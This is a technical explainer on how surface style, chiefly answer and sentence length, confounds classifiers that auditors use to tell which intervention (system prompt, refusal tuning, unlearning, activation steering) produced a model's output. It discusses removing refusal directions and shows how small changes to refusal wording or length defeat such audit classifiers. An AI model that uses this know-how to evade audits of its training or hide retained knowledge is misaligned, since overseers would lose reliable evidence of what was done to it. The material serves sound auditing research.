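# Surface style as a confound when classifying which intervention produced a model's output

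## What an intervention classifier does and what its accuracy can show

An intervention classifier is a program that reads a language model's output and predicts which intervention, if any, was used. An intervention is a deliberate change to a model or its input, such as putting standing instructions before every conversation, training the model further on new examples, trying to remove a piece of knowledge, or altering the model's internal signals while it runs. A condition is one version of the model in a comparison, with its own intervention or none. The classifier has to identify the condition from the text alone.

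Classifying interventions matters mainly for auditing. People outside the company that built a model usually reach it through an API, which takes a prompt and returns an answer, and much can change behind that API. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists fine-tuning, compression, distillation, a new system prompt and further reinforcement learning as possible changes. Most experiments so far compare one altered model with its original. Few classifiers choose among several kinds of intervention, so some of the evidence about them has to come from related tasks.

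### The interventions

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, billions of numbers set during training, turn the text so far into activations, which are temporary values that pass from layer to layer. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) classifies ways of adapting a model by what they change. Prompting changes the input, fine-tuning changes the weights, and steering changes the activations.

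A system prompt is text that the developer or operator places before the user's first message. It does not change the model's weights. In commercial products, it sets the assistant's identity, tools, output format and refusal behaviour, according to *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of a large collection of such prompts. Most of the leaked text in that collection is operational specification, and comparatively little of it concerns values or refusals.

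Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on prompts paired with desired answers, which makes it more likely to produce similar answers. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) describes a safety version that restricts the examples to demonstrations of refusal and material filtered for harm. Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to people's choices and then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimisation skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons.

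Unlearning aims to take something out. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the strict definition. Let $D$ be the training data and $F$ the forget set, the part whose influence has to go. The reference point is a model that somebody retrains from scratch on $D$ without $F$. An unlearning method succeeds, to within a tolerance $\tau$, if

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'), \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau,$$

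where $\Theta'$ is the unlearned model, $\Theta_R$ the retrained one, $\mathcal{L}$ the probability distribution over models that each procedure yields, and Dist some chosen measure of distance between distributions. Retraining a large model for every request costs far too much, so practical methods take short cuts. Some push the weights until the unwanted answers become improbable. Others scramble the activations that the unwanted questions evoke.

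Activation steering adds a vector to a model's activations while the model runs. To build the vector, a researcher usually runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, averages the activations at one layer over each set, and subtracts one average from the other. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) gives the example of harmful and harmless requests. If $v$ is the result, steering replaces each activation $r$ at that layer with $r + \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength. Removing an internal direction uses the same kind of vector but replaces $r$ with $r - (r\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v$, where $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length one. This deletes the part of the activation along that direction. Such edits can be very small and still have a large effect. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026)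 cites a finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction is enough to switch a chat model's refusals on or off.

### The usual procedure

The experimenter gives every condition the same prompts, because if the conditions answered different questions, the classifier could succeed by recognising the topic. The sampling settings, which govern how the model draws each next token from its probabilities, should also match. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) do both in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*. They also keep all answers to a given prompt together when they split the outputs into one part for finding differences and another for testing them. Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so a test on familiar prompts would partly measure memorisation.

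The text must then be converted into numbers. One way is to count features such as words per answer, bullet points, or uses of "sorry". The other is to pass the text through an encoder, a separate model that turns a passage into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar content or style have similar embeddings. Counts are easy to interpret, while embeddings capture more information about the text, but it is hard to tell what that information is.

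Finally the experimenter trains a classifier on labelled outputs and tests it on answers to prompts it has not met. The classifier can be quite simple. Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, put a two-layer neural network on top of a ready-made encoder to tell unlearned models from their originals, and its accuracy ran from 54% to 100% depending on the model, the unlearning method and the prompts. (With other labels, the same recipe identifies which of several unrelated models wrote a text.)

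A failure to tell two conditions apart may mean only that the experimenter chose the wrong prompts, a possibility that usually gets too little attention. Pope and colleagues compared Llama 2 with a version that other researchers had modified to unlearn the Harry Potter books, testing each group of related prompts separately. They found no reliable difference in any of 135 groups of questions about personality and values. They did find reliable differences in about ten of fifty groups of prompts that ask the model to complete a passage about a named person or thing.

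### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of test outputs that the classifier labels correctly. The baseline is chance, which is 50% for two equally common conditions and 33% for three. If one condition supplies 90% of the outputs, a classifier can reach 90% accuracy by always naming that condition, without learning to distinguish between conditions.

With three or more conditions, a single accuracy figure can also hide which ones the classifier can tell apart. Suppose a classifier recognises one of three equally common conditions every time and guesses at random between the other two. Its accuracy is $\tfrac13 + \tfrac23\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac23$, twice the chance level, even though it cannot separate two of the conditions. A confusion matrix, which counts how often each condition is labelled as each of the others, shows this.

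Many classifiers produce a score first and turn it into a label by means of a cut-off. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) measures the scores directly, for two conditions at a time. Call outputs of one condition positive and outputs of the other negative. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

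$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac12 P(s_+ = s_-).$$

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect separation. It doesn't depend on the cut-off or on how common each condition is, so it is easier to compare across experiments than accuracy.

Pope and colleagues used a classifier made of two language models. One reads sample answers from both conditions and describes how they differ, and the other scores unseen answers from 0 to 100 by how well they fit that description. The average AUROC was 0.94 when a hidden instruction gave the altered model a persona, and between 0.70 and 0.74 for a model further trained on another model's reasoning. For the Harry Potter unlearning it was about 0.59, even though the average covers only descriptions that had passed a statistical test. At 0.59, given one answer from each condition, the scores put the pair in the right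 order 59 times in 100. This shows a real difference between the two bodies of text but is weak evidence about any single answer.

### Three models that fail to answer the same questions

Three versions of the same model might all fail to give correct answers to questions about a private individual who has asked for the deletion of their personal data, such as where the person went to school. The prompted version has a system prompt with an instruction to decline such questions. The refusal-tuned version has no such instruction, but its developer fine-tuned it on examples in which the model declines them. The unlearned version has gone through an unlearning procedure meant to remove the knowledge itself.

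Yoon and colleagues would keep the word "unlearning" for the last of these, and then only if the model behaves like one retrained without the data. They class the prompted version as an inference-time intervention and the refusal-tuned version as behavioural refusal. Many benchmarks blur the distinction because they count failed answers, which instructions alone can produce. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) told models to answer as if they had never known the Harry Potter books. This halved the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2's score for familiarity with the books without changing its weights. GPT-4 with the same instruction scored as less familiar than any of the fine-tuned Llama models, though a comparison between models of such different ability is loose. On a benchmark of fictional authors, however, a one-line instruction did not change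 the answers at all, and the researchers had to filter the output, which also leaves the weights unchanged.

An auditor has practical reasons to care which intervention was used. Anyone who can run the prompted version without its system prompt has the original model back. The refusal-tuned version may still hold every fact about the person and have learned only to decline to share them. The difference may also matter legally. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2024) distinguish removing data's influence from suppressing outputs. They argue that a statute demanding removal would probably not accept a method that only suppresses, though suppression could be enough under other rules.

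The developer is better placed than any outsider to establish what was done to a model. In *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026) argue that a provider owes the user evidence of deletion, and they propose an audit that compares the probabilities the original and unlearned models assign to the same answers. Their AUROC measures how well the difference in probabilities separates data the user wanted deleted from data the provider kept, not how well a classifier can identify which condition produced a text. The audit also requires access to both models. An outside auditor may have only answers, so a classifier that works from answers is appealing.

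The label "unlearned" means that someone ran an unlearning procedure on the model, but the procedure may not have removed the information. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, distinguish three possible outcomes: behavioural suppression, where the model merely stops producing the information under ordinary questioning; a weakening of the information in the model's internal representations; and true forgetting, where the model is equivalent to one that never saw the data. None of the methods they reviewed achieved true forgetting. Some methods work largely by training in wrong or irrelevant material, which *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) counts as adding knowledge. A classifier could therefore recognise the unlearned model every time even if the person's data were still in the weights.

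### Two claims behind one figure

Suppose a classifier trained on answers from these three versions labels 95% of new answers correctly. That figure might be used to support two different claims. The first, about origin, is that a given output came from the unlearned version. The second, about mechanism, is that the output shows the internal change that unlearning made. Mechanism here means the change in the model's internal computation through which an intervention alters behaviour. This reference is about the difference between these two claims.

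The accuracy figure directly supports the claim about origin, as long as the new outputs come from the same three versions under similar prompts and settings. This holds whatever the classifier relied on, even if it was surface style, meaning features that anyone can see in the text without knowing the model's internals, such as length, stock phrases, formatting and word frequencies.

Whether a classifier relies on surface style matters a great deal for claims about mechanism. *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides an example, although nobody there trained a classifier. The researchers wanted a model that reads events in a paranoid way. When they instructed the base model to act paranoid, it also reminded the reader that it was an AI and advised seeking professional help. A version fine-tuned for the trait left these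 disclaimers out. A program that searched for the phrase "As an AI" might therefore sort the two sets of answers very well. The disclaimers may be a clue to mechanism, since they suggest that the model's earlier safety training was still active under the instruction. But another line in the prompt might have suppressed them, and fine-tuning examples that contained them would probably have taught the other version to produce them. With both changes, the program's verdicts would reverse, even though one model's paranoia would still come from an instruction and the other's from its weights.

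A real difference inside a model may not appear in its text. Cooper and colleagues make the general point: "Models are not equivalent to their outputs." Mishra and colleagues prove that activation steering almost surely puts a model into internal states that no prompt can produce. The possible prompts are countable, so the states they lead to are scattered points in a continuous space, and a shift by a steering vector has probability zero of landing exactly on another such point. Even a vector built to force a match at one token loses the match at the next. A steered refusal and a prompted refusal therefore differ inside the model, but they may be the same sentence, because many internal states lead to the same choice of words.

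Pope and colleagues write that a description has passed a test of prediction if it lets a second model tell two conditions apart, but that it need not be an accurate causal account of why the models differ. The same caution applies to the auditor's 95% accuracy. If the next developer words its system prompt differently, or fine-tunes on shorter refusals, the auditor will be examining a version the classifier didn't learn from. Accuracy on the original three versions is no assurance that the classifier can still tell a model instructed to decline from one that lacks the knowledge.

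## Why a classifier learns surface style

The auditor's classifier receives only the model's outputs. An intervention changes what the model computes, which changes the content of its answers. For example, the unlearned version can no longer name the person's school. A claim about mechanism concerns this path from intervention through computation to content. But the intervention usually also changes how the model writes, often in ways that have little to do with the intervention's purpose, and the experimenter may introduce further differences while collecting the outputs.

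### How style comes to differ between conditions

Fine-tuning passes on the style of its training examples along with their content. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to identify which of two models wrote a text. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, open models from Meta and Google, on the same dialogues written by ChatGPT, the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They also fine-tuned two copies of a third model, one on Llama's answers and one on Gemma's. A classifier told these copies apart 98.9% of the time, even though both had the same starting weights and the same kind of intervention. In the auditor's case, whoever wrote the example refusals chose their length and whether they open with an apology, and the refusal-tuned version will tend to reproduce those choices.

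Such training may even change mostly style. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compares base models with versions tuned into assistants. At most positions in a text, both rank the same token first. They differ mainly on stylistic tokens, such as transitional words and safety disclaimers.

With steering, style also depends on the strength of the intervention. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) steered a model towards seven kinds of question. Larger coefficients produced the intended kind more reliably but lowered the scores for fluency and format. Strong steering can also change length. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one of three methods lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 when steering strongly towards compassion.

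Two interventions with the same aim can have very different side effects. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares steering a model towards a trait with prompting for it. Coherence averaged 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting. A classifier could probably separate the two conditions quite well on coherence alone, with no information about the trait or how either method produces it.

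The remaining differences are pipeline artifacts, which come from how the experimenter collected or processed the outputs, not from the intervention. For example, a lower maximum answer length for one condition cuts some of its answers off mid-sentence. Mismatched sampling settings may do less harm than expected. When Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to tell which of two sampling methods had produced an answer from a single Llama model, the highest accuracy for any pair was 59.6%.

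### In what sense style is a confound

Style that the intervention causes is, strictly speaking, a post-treatment variable, meaning one that the intervention affects, and not a confounder. *On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) compares several definitions from statistics and epidemiology, all of them limited to variables settled before the treatment, or at least unaffected by it. For example, a patient's age can confound a drug trial without random assignment, because age may influence both who takes the drug and who recovers. The length of an unlearned model's answers is instead affected by the unlearning. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), post-treatment variables are fundamentally different from pre-existing characteristics, and an auditor who simply holds one constant may remove part of the real effect.

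Pipeline artifacts can be confounders in the strict sense. If one team made the unlearned model and collected its answers using the team's own settings, the choice of team affected both the intervention and the style of the answers.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) presents causal graphs for text classification, including one in which the label causes the text, as when a reviewer's star rating of a film shapes the wording of the review. Intervention classification has the same structure, because the intervention produces the output. A property that shouldn't matter, such as the film's genre, may still correlate with the label, either through a common cause or because of how the data were selected. If a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and horror films attract that many only when they are excellent, then genre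 predicts rating in that dataset. Discarding incoherent outputs is a similar form of selection, since it may remove many more steered answers than prompted ones, and the answers that remain may not be typical.

Veitch and colleagues write that whether an association is spurious depends on the use. A stock apology is a good clue for an auditor who only wants to know where a text came from. It is still a confound in the looser sense that experimenters use, of something that varies along with the factor of interest and could explain the result instead. The classifier's 95% accuracy could come from signs of missing knowledge or just from the unlearned model writing longer answers, and the figure would be the same either way. A surface feature that predicts the condition without being evidence for the claimed mechanism is called a stylistic artifact.

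### What the most accurate classifier would do

Split an output $x$ into its surface features $s$ and everything else, $r$. For two conditions $A$ and $B$, the likelihood ratio is the probability of the output under $A$ divided by its probability under $B$. Since $p(x) = p(s)\,p(r \mid s)$, the logarithm of this ratio is a sum:

$$\log\frac{p_A(x)}{p_B(x)} = \log\frac{p_A(s)}{p_B(s)} + \log\frac{p_A(r\mid s)}{p_B(r\mid s)}.$$

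The first term is the evidence from style, and the second is the evidence the rest of the text adds once the style is known. When both conditions are equally common, no classifier can make fewer errors than one that answers $A$ whenever the sum is positive. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) uses this result to work out how well any detector could separate human from machine writing. Training for accuracy pushes a classifier towards this sum and does not favour the second term over the first. Leaving style out reduces accuracy unless the second term is always large enough to determine the sign of the sum by itself.

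Length makes a convenient example. Suppose that answers from the refusal-tuned version average 80 words and answers from the unlearned version 110, and that both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 30. For an answer of $\ell$ words, the style term in favour of the unlearned version works out at

$$\frac{\ell - 95}{30}.$$

The score is positive for answers longer than 95 words, the midpoint between the two versions' mean lengths. An answer of 125 words scores 1, which makes it about 2.7 times as probable under the unlearned version as under the other. A classifier that cuts at 95 words is right with probability $\Phi(15/30) \approx 0.69$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. The AUROC is the probability that a random answer from the unlearned version is longer than a random answer from the other. The difference between their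 lengths has a mean of 30 and a standard deviation of $30\sqrt2$, so the AUROC is $\Phi(1/\sqrt2) \approx 0.76$.

An auditor can usually ask more than one question. The average length of ten independent answers has a standard deviation of $30/\sqrt{10} \approx 9.5$ words, and the same cut-off now gives an accuracy of $\Phi(15/9.5) \approx 0.94$. The auditor has gone from 69% to 94% and learned nothing about mechanism. (Averaging helps less if all ten answer the same prompt.)

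With enough samples, a detector can pick up any difference between two kinds of text, however small. Chakraborty and colleagues measure the distance $\delta$ between two kinds of text as the largest gap between their probabilities of falling in any given set of texts. At $\delta = 0.1$, even the best detector has an AUROC of only about 0.6 on a single sample. The AUROC approaches 1 with more samples, and the number needed grows roughly as $1/\delta^2$. High accuracy on pooled outputs can therefore come from a very slight difference in style.

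Suppose the two conditions also differ in content, with averages half a standard deviation apart on a measure that is independent of length. A classifier using content alone would be 60% accurate, and one using the best combination of content and length would be 71% accurate. Dropping length from this combination lowers accuracy by eleven percentage points, while dropping content, the part that might bear on mechanism, lowers it by only two.

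### Tests that models solved from half the input

Researchers in language processing met this problem well before anyone classified interventions. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. To build SNLI, a large dataset of these pairs, researchers showed paid workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67% of them correctly, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied sources, its accuracy was between 52% and 54%.

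The question has no proper answer without the premise. The classifier had instead learned the workers' writing habits. Workers who needed a contradiction often used words like "nobody" and "never". For a neutral sentence, they tended to add a purpose or a reason, which made it longer. The median neutral hypothesis had nine tokens, while 60% of the hypotheses that followed from their premise had seven or fewer. This is close to the auditor's situation, because the label was an instruction to a writer and the quickest way to follow it affected the wording and length of the text.

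Systems that read both sentences benefited from the same marks. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues tested on SNLI scored 93.4% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right and 72.7% on the others. Deleting the easy examples may not solve the problem, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" leaves the word mainly in the other two classes and makes it a clue to those. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) extends the test to ten datasets and recommends reporting it for future datasets. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) finds similar traces in data written by language models, and different models seem to leave some of the same traces.

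A classifier can learn to rely on a clue that appears in only a few of its training examples. In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) put an unusual quotation mark in front of the hypothesis in 10% of the training examples labelled "entailment", which means that the hypothesis follows from its premise. When they added the mark to every example in a test set, the model labelled all of them "entailment". Its accuracy on ordinary test data was still about 82%, so the usual check didn't reveal the problem. The likelihood ratio explains both results. When the mark is present, the ratio is very large, because the mark almost never occurred with another label. Its absence is weak evidence, because 90% of the entailment examples lacked it too. A stock refusal that only one condition produces, even occasionally, would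 have the same effect.

### Which of two features wins

This is an example of shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines the term in a way that fits the split into $s$ and $r$. It divides a classifier's input into a core part and a spurious part. In the training data, the spurious part carries information about the label that the core part lacks, but it carries no such information when the classifier is used. Shortcut learning is when the classifier relies on the spurious part.

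The likelihood ratio explains why a classifier uses style, but an ideal classifier would also use all the other evidence. Real classifiers often don't, partly because of the order in which they learn features. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved this for a small neural network trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the weights a little after each batch of examples to reduce the errors. The label depends on whether two inputs are the same or different, while a third input agrees with the label in nearly every example. The network learns to use the third input first, at an exponential rate. It soon classifies most examples correctly by a wide margin, which leaves little error to learn from, so the weights for the true rule stay small. Accuracy ends up near 100% on examples where the third input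 agrees with the label and near 0% on the rest.

The proof requires an almost perfect correlation. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that with a weaker correlation, the network eventually learns the true rule too but doesn't forget the shortcut. Similarly, an intervention classifier can read length or an opening apology directly from the text, but to judge whether an answer reflects real ignorance, it has to combine several parts of the answer with the question.

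A classifier can even favor an easily extracted feature over a more reliable one. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) generated data in which one feature indicated the right label 90% of the time and another, 64 times as large in the input, did so 85% of the time. Networks with nonlinear layers relied on the larger feature more than the statistically best classifier would have, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models were nearly free of it. A linear classifier on simple counts should therefore weight length about as much as its predictive value warrants, while a deep encoder may give it more weight.

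Other experiments have measured which of two features a classifier learns from actual text when either one would predict the label. The researchers chose 37 features with two values each, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, and refusing or complying. They trained classifiers on passages in which two features always went together, then tested the classifiers on passages in which those features did not. For instance, a classifier trained on Spanish code and English prose sorted new passages by language and ignored whether they were code. From many such tests, the researchers gave each feature a single strength score, similar to a chess rating. The difference between two features' scores predicted which one the classifier would use in 92% of new pairs when the classifier was a fine-tuned small language model. For activation probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal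 activations instead of its text, the figure was 96%.

The language of the passage was among the strongest features. Lying, sycophancy and references to being an AI, the sort of thing auditors want to detect, were among the weakest. Telling the fine-tuned classifier which feature to look for usually helped, but it barely changed the probes. Adding training passages in which the two features disagreed, labelled by the weaker one, also helped unless the other was much stronger. None of these classifiers had to identify an intervention. When the researchers let six features vary together instead of two, the fine-tuned classifiers and the probes agreed less on the ranking. Model outputs differ in far more than six ways, so the ranking may not carry over to them.

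Models do not always rely on the surface feature. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) found that language models given a few examples in the prompt tend to sort reviews by sentiment rather than by length or single words. On some sentence-pair tasks, however, the base model preferred shallow cues such as shared words, while the version trained to follow instructions used meaning. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) found that the encoder RoBERTa comes to prefer grammatical rules to surface ones, such as whether "the" precedes "a", but only after a great deal of pretraining. The training method also has an effect. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), networks trained with Adam relied less on the simple spurious feature than those trained with plain SGD.

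The arrangement of the data may have the largest influence. Liu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Style or Content?*, studied the reverse problem, in which style is the target and content the shortcut. They trained a classifier to distinguish two English translations of the Bible. When the training passages for each translation came from different parts of the text, accuracy was 94.9% on test data arranged the same way, but 55.3% on test data in which both translations covered the same passages. A classifier trained on shared passages scored between about 86% and 89% under every test arrangement. Giving every condition the same prompts similarly helps keep a classifier from relying on content, but the usual procedure has no equivalent control for style.

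### Style as evidence of the intervention

One could object that learning surface style is not a fault. If unlearning makes answers longer, then long answers are real evidence of unlearning.

The objection is right about identifying the source of a text, and strong evidence supports it. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise four models from their answers to one collection of prompts, then tested the classifiers on the models' answers to three other collections. Accuracy never fell below 88%, against a chance level of 25%. Habits of style evidently persist across very different questions. But the test answers came from the same four unaltered models as the training answers.

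A developer can reword a refusal template, the fixed wording a model uses to decline a request, in a few minutes, so an auditor can't count on that wording staying the same. A classifier may become much less accurate when a familiar cue stops being informative. Du and colleagues' model, which judged whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim, was right 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time on a test set in which the telltale words appeared equally often with both answers.

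Suppose the developer of the unlearned version in the word-count example shortens its answers to an average of 80 words, like those of the refusal-tuned version. The content is as informative as before, but the classifier that combined length and content now labels most answers as refusal-tuned, and its accuracy drops from 71% to 54%. A classifier that never used length would still be right 60% of the time.

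A classifier can only choose from the labels it was trained on, even when the output comes from a new model. Sun and colleagues left one model at a time out of the training data, then had the classifier label the omitted model's answers. It attributed 82.8% of the answers from xAI's Grok to ChatGPT. An auditor who examines an unfamiliar model, or an intervention outside the original three, will also get one of the three known labels, possibly only because the phrasing is similar.

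To avoid such failures, Veitch and colleagues require a classifier to be counterfactually invariant to a property, meaning that its prediction would stay the same if only that property were different. They prove that, when the label causes the text, the best invariant classifier on the training data remains the best invariant classifier after the link between the property and the label changes. The proof covers links that come from a common cause or from selection, so it applies to pipeline artifacts. It does not cover length differences that unlearning itself produces, and a classifier that ignored those differences might miss part of the unlearning's effect.

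## Response length and sentence length

A cut-off on answer length alone gave 69% accuracy in the auditor's word-count example. The lengths in that example were invented, but real interventions also change length, sometimes by a similar amount. Because length is easy to count, experimenters often suspect it first when a classifier does surprisingly well, and they are often right. In one carefully documented case, though, nearly all the evidence pointed to length until an experiment ruled it out.

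### Three measures of length

Response length is the number of words, tokens or characters in the whole answer. Sentence length is the number of words per sentence, and word length is the number of characters per word. *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) feeds both sentence length and word length to a classifier, and ends a sentence at every full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. Under that rule, a bulleted list without full stops counts as one long sentence, so an intervention that only changes formatting can appear to change sentence length.

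Few studies measure sentence length under different interventions. *Creative Priming* (Albalak, Gabriel et al., 2026) compared ways of making a model more creative. One used reinforcement learning to reward the model for good answers that differed from one another. Another, creative priming, left the model's weights unchanged and added a short text written by a second model to each prompt. After the reinforcement learning, sentences averaged 5.4 words and responses 23 tokens, compared with 20.9 words and 141 tokens with priming. Priming gave the longest sentences in the comparison even though its responses were shorter than the reference model's, so sentence length and response length can move in opposite directions. Neither method's reward included a term for length. A classifier could probably tell these two interventions apart by sentence length alone, although both had the same aim.

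The evidence for steering is weaker. In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) steered GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model, towards Herman Melville's prose. Average sentence length rose from 18.4 words to 20.7 with one method and 21.8 with another, while average word length fell from 5.24 characters to 4.71 and 4.62. Response length was fixed at 250 tokens. The averages come from only three prompts, and the paper gives conflicting effect sizes for the neurons behind the steering. The steering was also meant to change style, so the result does not show how much sentence length changes as a side effect.

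### How an intervention changes length

Fine-tuning a model on short answers does not always make it write short answers. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a case in which the researchers cut each training answer to match the length of a corresponding answer in another training set. The median outputs after fine-tuning were 1,305, 1,300 and 1,314 characters long, all within 12 characters of the neutral comparison version. The cutting did change the content of the training answers, because it kept the opening, where an answer commits to a position, and removed later questions and qualifications. The auditor's refusal-tuned version may likewise pick up the wording of its example refusals without their length, so knowing the training data does not replace measuring the outputs.

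Refusals are usually shorter than full answers, because the model declines in a sentence or two and then ends its turn. They can be longer when a full answer would be very short. Alam (2026), in *What Does a Bias Head Measure?*, asked models to choose between two social groups, for example by saying whether men or women are more trustworthy. Responses averaged 25.2 tokens when the model chose a group and 49.0 when it declined or hedged.

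Strong steering can make a model repeat itself. In *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026), steering Google's Gemma 2 hard along one direction reduced the ratio of distinct tokens to all tokens in its output to 0.13, compared with about 0.8 for coherent text. A model that keeps repeating itself may never produce the token that ends the answer, in which case the output runs to the token limit.

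The limit can affect one condition more than another. Suppose again that answers from the refusal-tuned version average 80 words and answers from the unlearned version 110, each with a standard deviation of 30. A limit of 140 words would cut short about 2% of the first group and 16% of the second. This hides part of the difference in length but adds a new clue, because the cut answers break off mid-sentence.

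Requesting the same length in every condition may not make the outputs equally long. The prompts in *Narrative Flattening* (2026) specified a length for the story continuations, but the base model's continuations were much shorter than those of versions with further training. The differences in theme and emotion that the researchers were studying remained after they adjusted for length.

### Internal edits that changed length

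Jisun looked for a direction in Gemma's activations that corresponds to cognitive empathy, meaning that the text expresses an understanding of what the other person is going through. Jisun built a candidate direction from counselling exchanges rated high or low in empathy, then removed it from every layer while Gemma answered 50 prompts, most of them emotional. For comparison, Gemma answered the same prompts with each of five random directions removed. Answers averaged 65.9 words with the empathy direction removed and 100.2 words with a random direction removed.

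Two automated scorers rated the answers for cognitive empathy. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, gave marks from 1 to 7, and a classifier trained on annotated exchanges gave scores from 0 to 2. Removing the empathy direction lowered the judge's average by 0.40 and the classifier's by 0.20. To see how much of each drop went with the shorter answers, Jisun fitted the equation

$$\text{score} = a_p + \beta \cdot \text{ablated} + \gamma \cdot \text{words},$$

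where $a_p$ is a separate baseline for each prompt and "ablated" is 1 if the empathy direction is missing and 0 otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ estimates the change in score between answers of equal length to the same prompt.

The judge gave about 0.0067 points more for each extra word, so the loss of 34 words accounts for roughly 0.23 of the 0.40-point drop in its score. With the prompt baselines also included, the remaining drop was 0.13, and its confidence interval included zero. The classifier's drop hardly changed, from 0.199 to 0.193. The classifier reads only the first 64 tokens, so a longer answer can do little to raise its score.

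Length is a post-treatment variable here, so the part of the judge's drop that disappeared was not necessarily an artifact. Removing the direction may have made the model express less understanding partly by making it write less. The adjustment is also uncertain because the edit almost always shortened the answer, which left few pairs of equal length to compare. A second analysis, using averages for each prompt, found a similar drop in the classifier's score, with a p-value of 0.06. The effect appeared in only one of three models, and the classifier was crude, never using the middle of its three levels in a test on 617 items. Still, the two scorers rated the same answers, and adjusting for length removed most of the judge's drop but almost none of the classifier's.

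Removing a refusal direction can change the length of a model's output even when the model has nothing to refuse. In *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, Fafuła (2026) compared open models from the Gemma and Qwen families with versions edited to remove that direction from their weights. The models made 21,600 predictions of whether 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall in each of 18 weeks, and the originals never refused. The prompt also asked for a one-sentence "confession" arguing against the model's own prediction. These confessions were on average 4.0 words longer in the edited Gemma and 7.4 words longer in the edited Qwen.

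The edited models wrote longer confessions. The prompt asked for one sentence, so this is close to a difference in sentence length, although nobody counted the sentences. The outputs were in Polish, and Fafuła treats the result as exploratory. Both edited models used more concessive words such as "although", which may explain some of the extra length. A classifier could use the length of the confessions to recognise the edited models without learning anything about refusals. Fafuła also had to discard the edited Gemma's first set of outputs and collect new ones, because the model came with an outdated template that garbled the system prompt.

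Alam found an even larger change in length after silencing ten attention heads, components that carry information between positions in the text. A published method had linked these heads to social bias. The edit did not change the behaviour of interest, which was Qwen 2.5's choice or refusal on each of 100 questions, but the average answer grew from 19.2 to 44.8 tokens. Silencing random sets of heads also lengthened the answers, in one case by more, so the extra length was not specific to the supposed bias heads.

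### When length alone rivals a detector

Response length alone can classify outputs almost as well as much more elaborate methods. The best evidence comes from research on detecting hallucinations, which are false statements by a model. *The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak et al., 2025) had Llama 3.1 and Mistral answer questions from three datasets, sampling ten answers to each question. It then tried to identify wrong answers using only the length of a single answer, the average length of the ten, or the standard deviation of their lengths.

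For Llama, the standard deviation of answer length gave an average AUROC of 0.751. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the ten answers differ in meaning, gave 0.773, and Eigenscore, which measures how much their internal activations differ, gave 0.747. For Mistral, the best of the three length measures was average length at 0.713, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.694 for Eigenscore. The standard deviation was only 0.610 on Mistral, so the most useful length measure depends on the model. Eigenscore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, which suggests that it may largely be measuring length.

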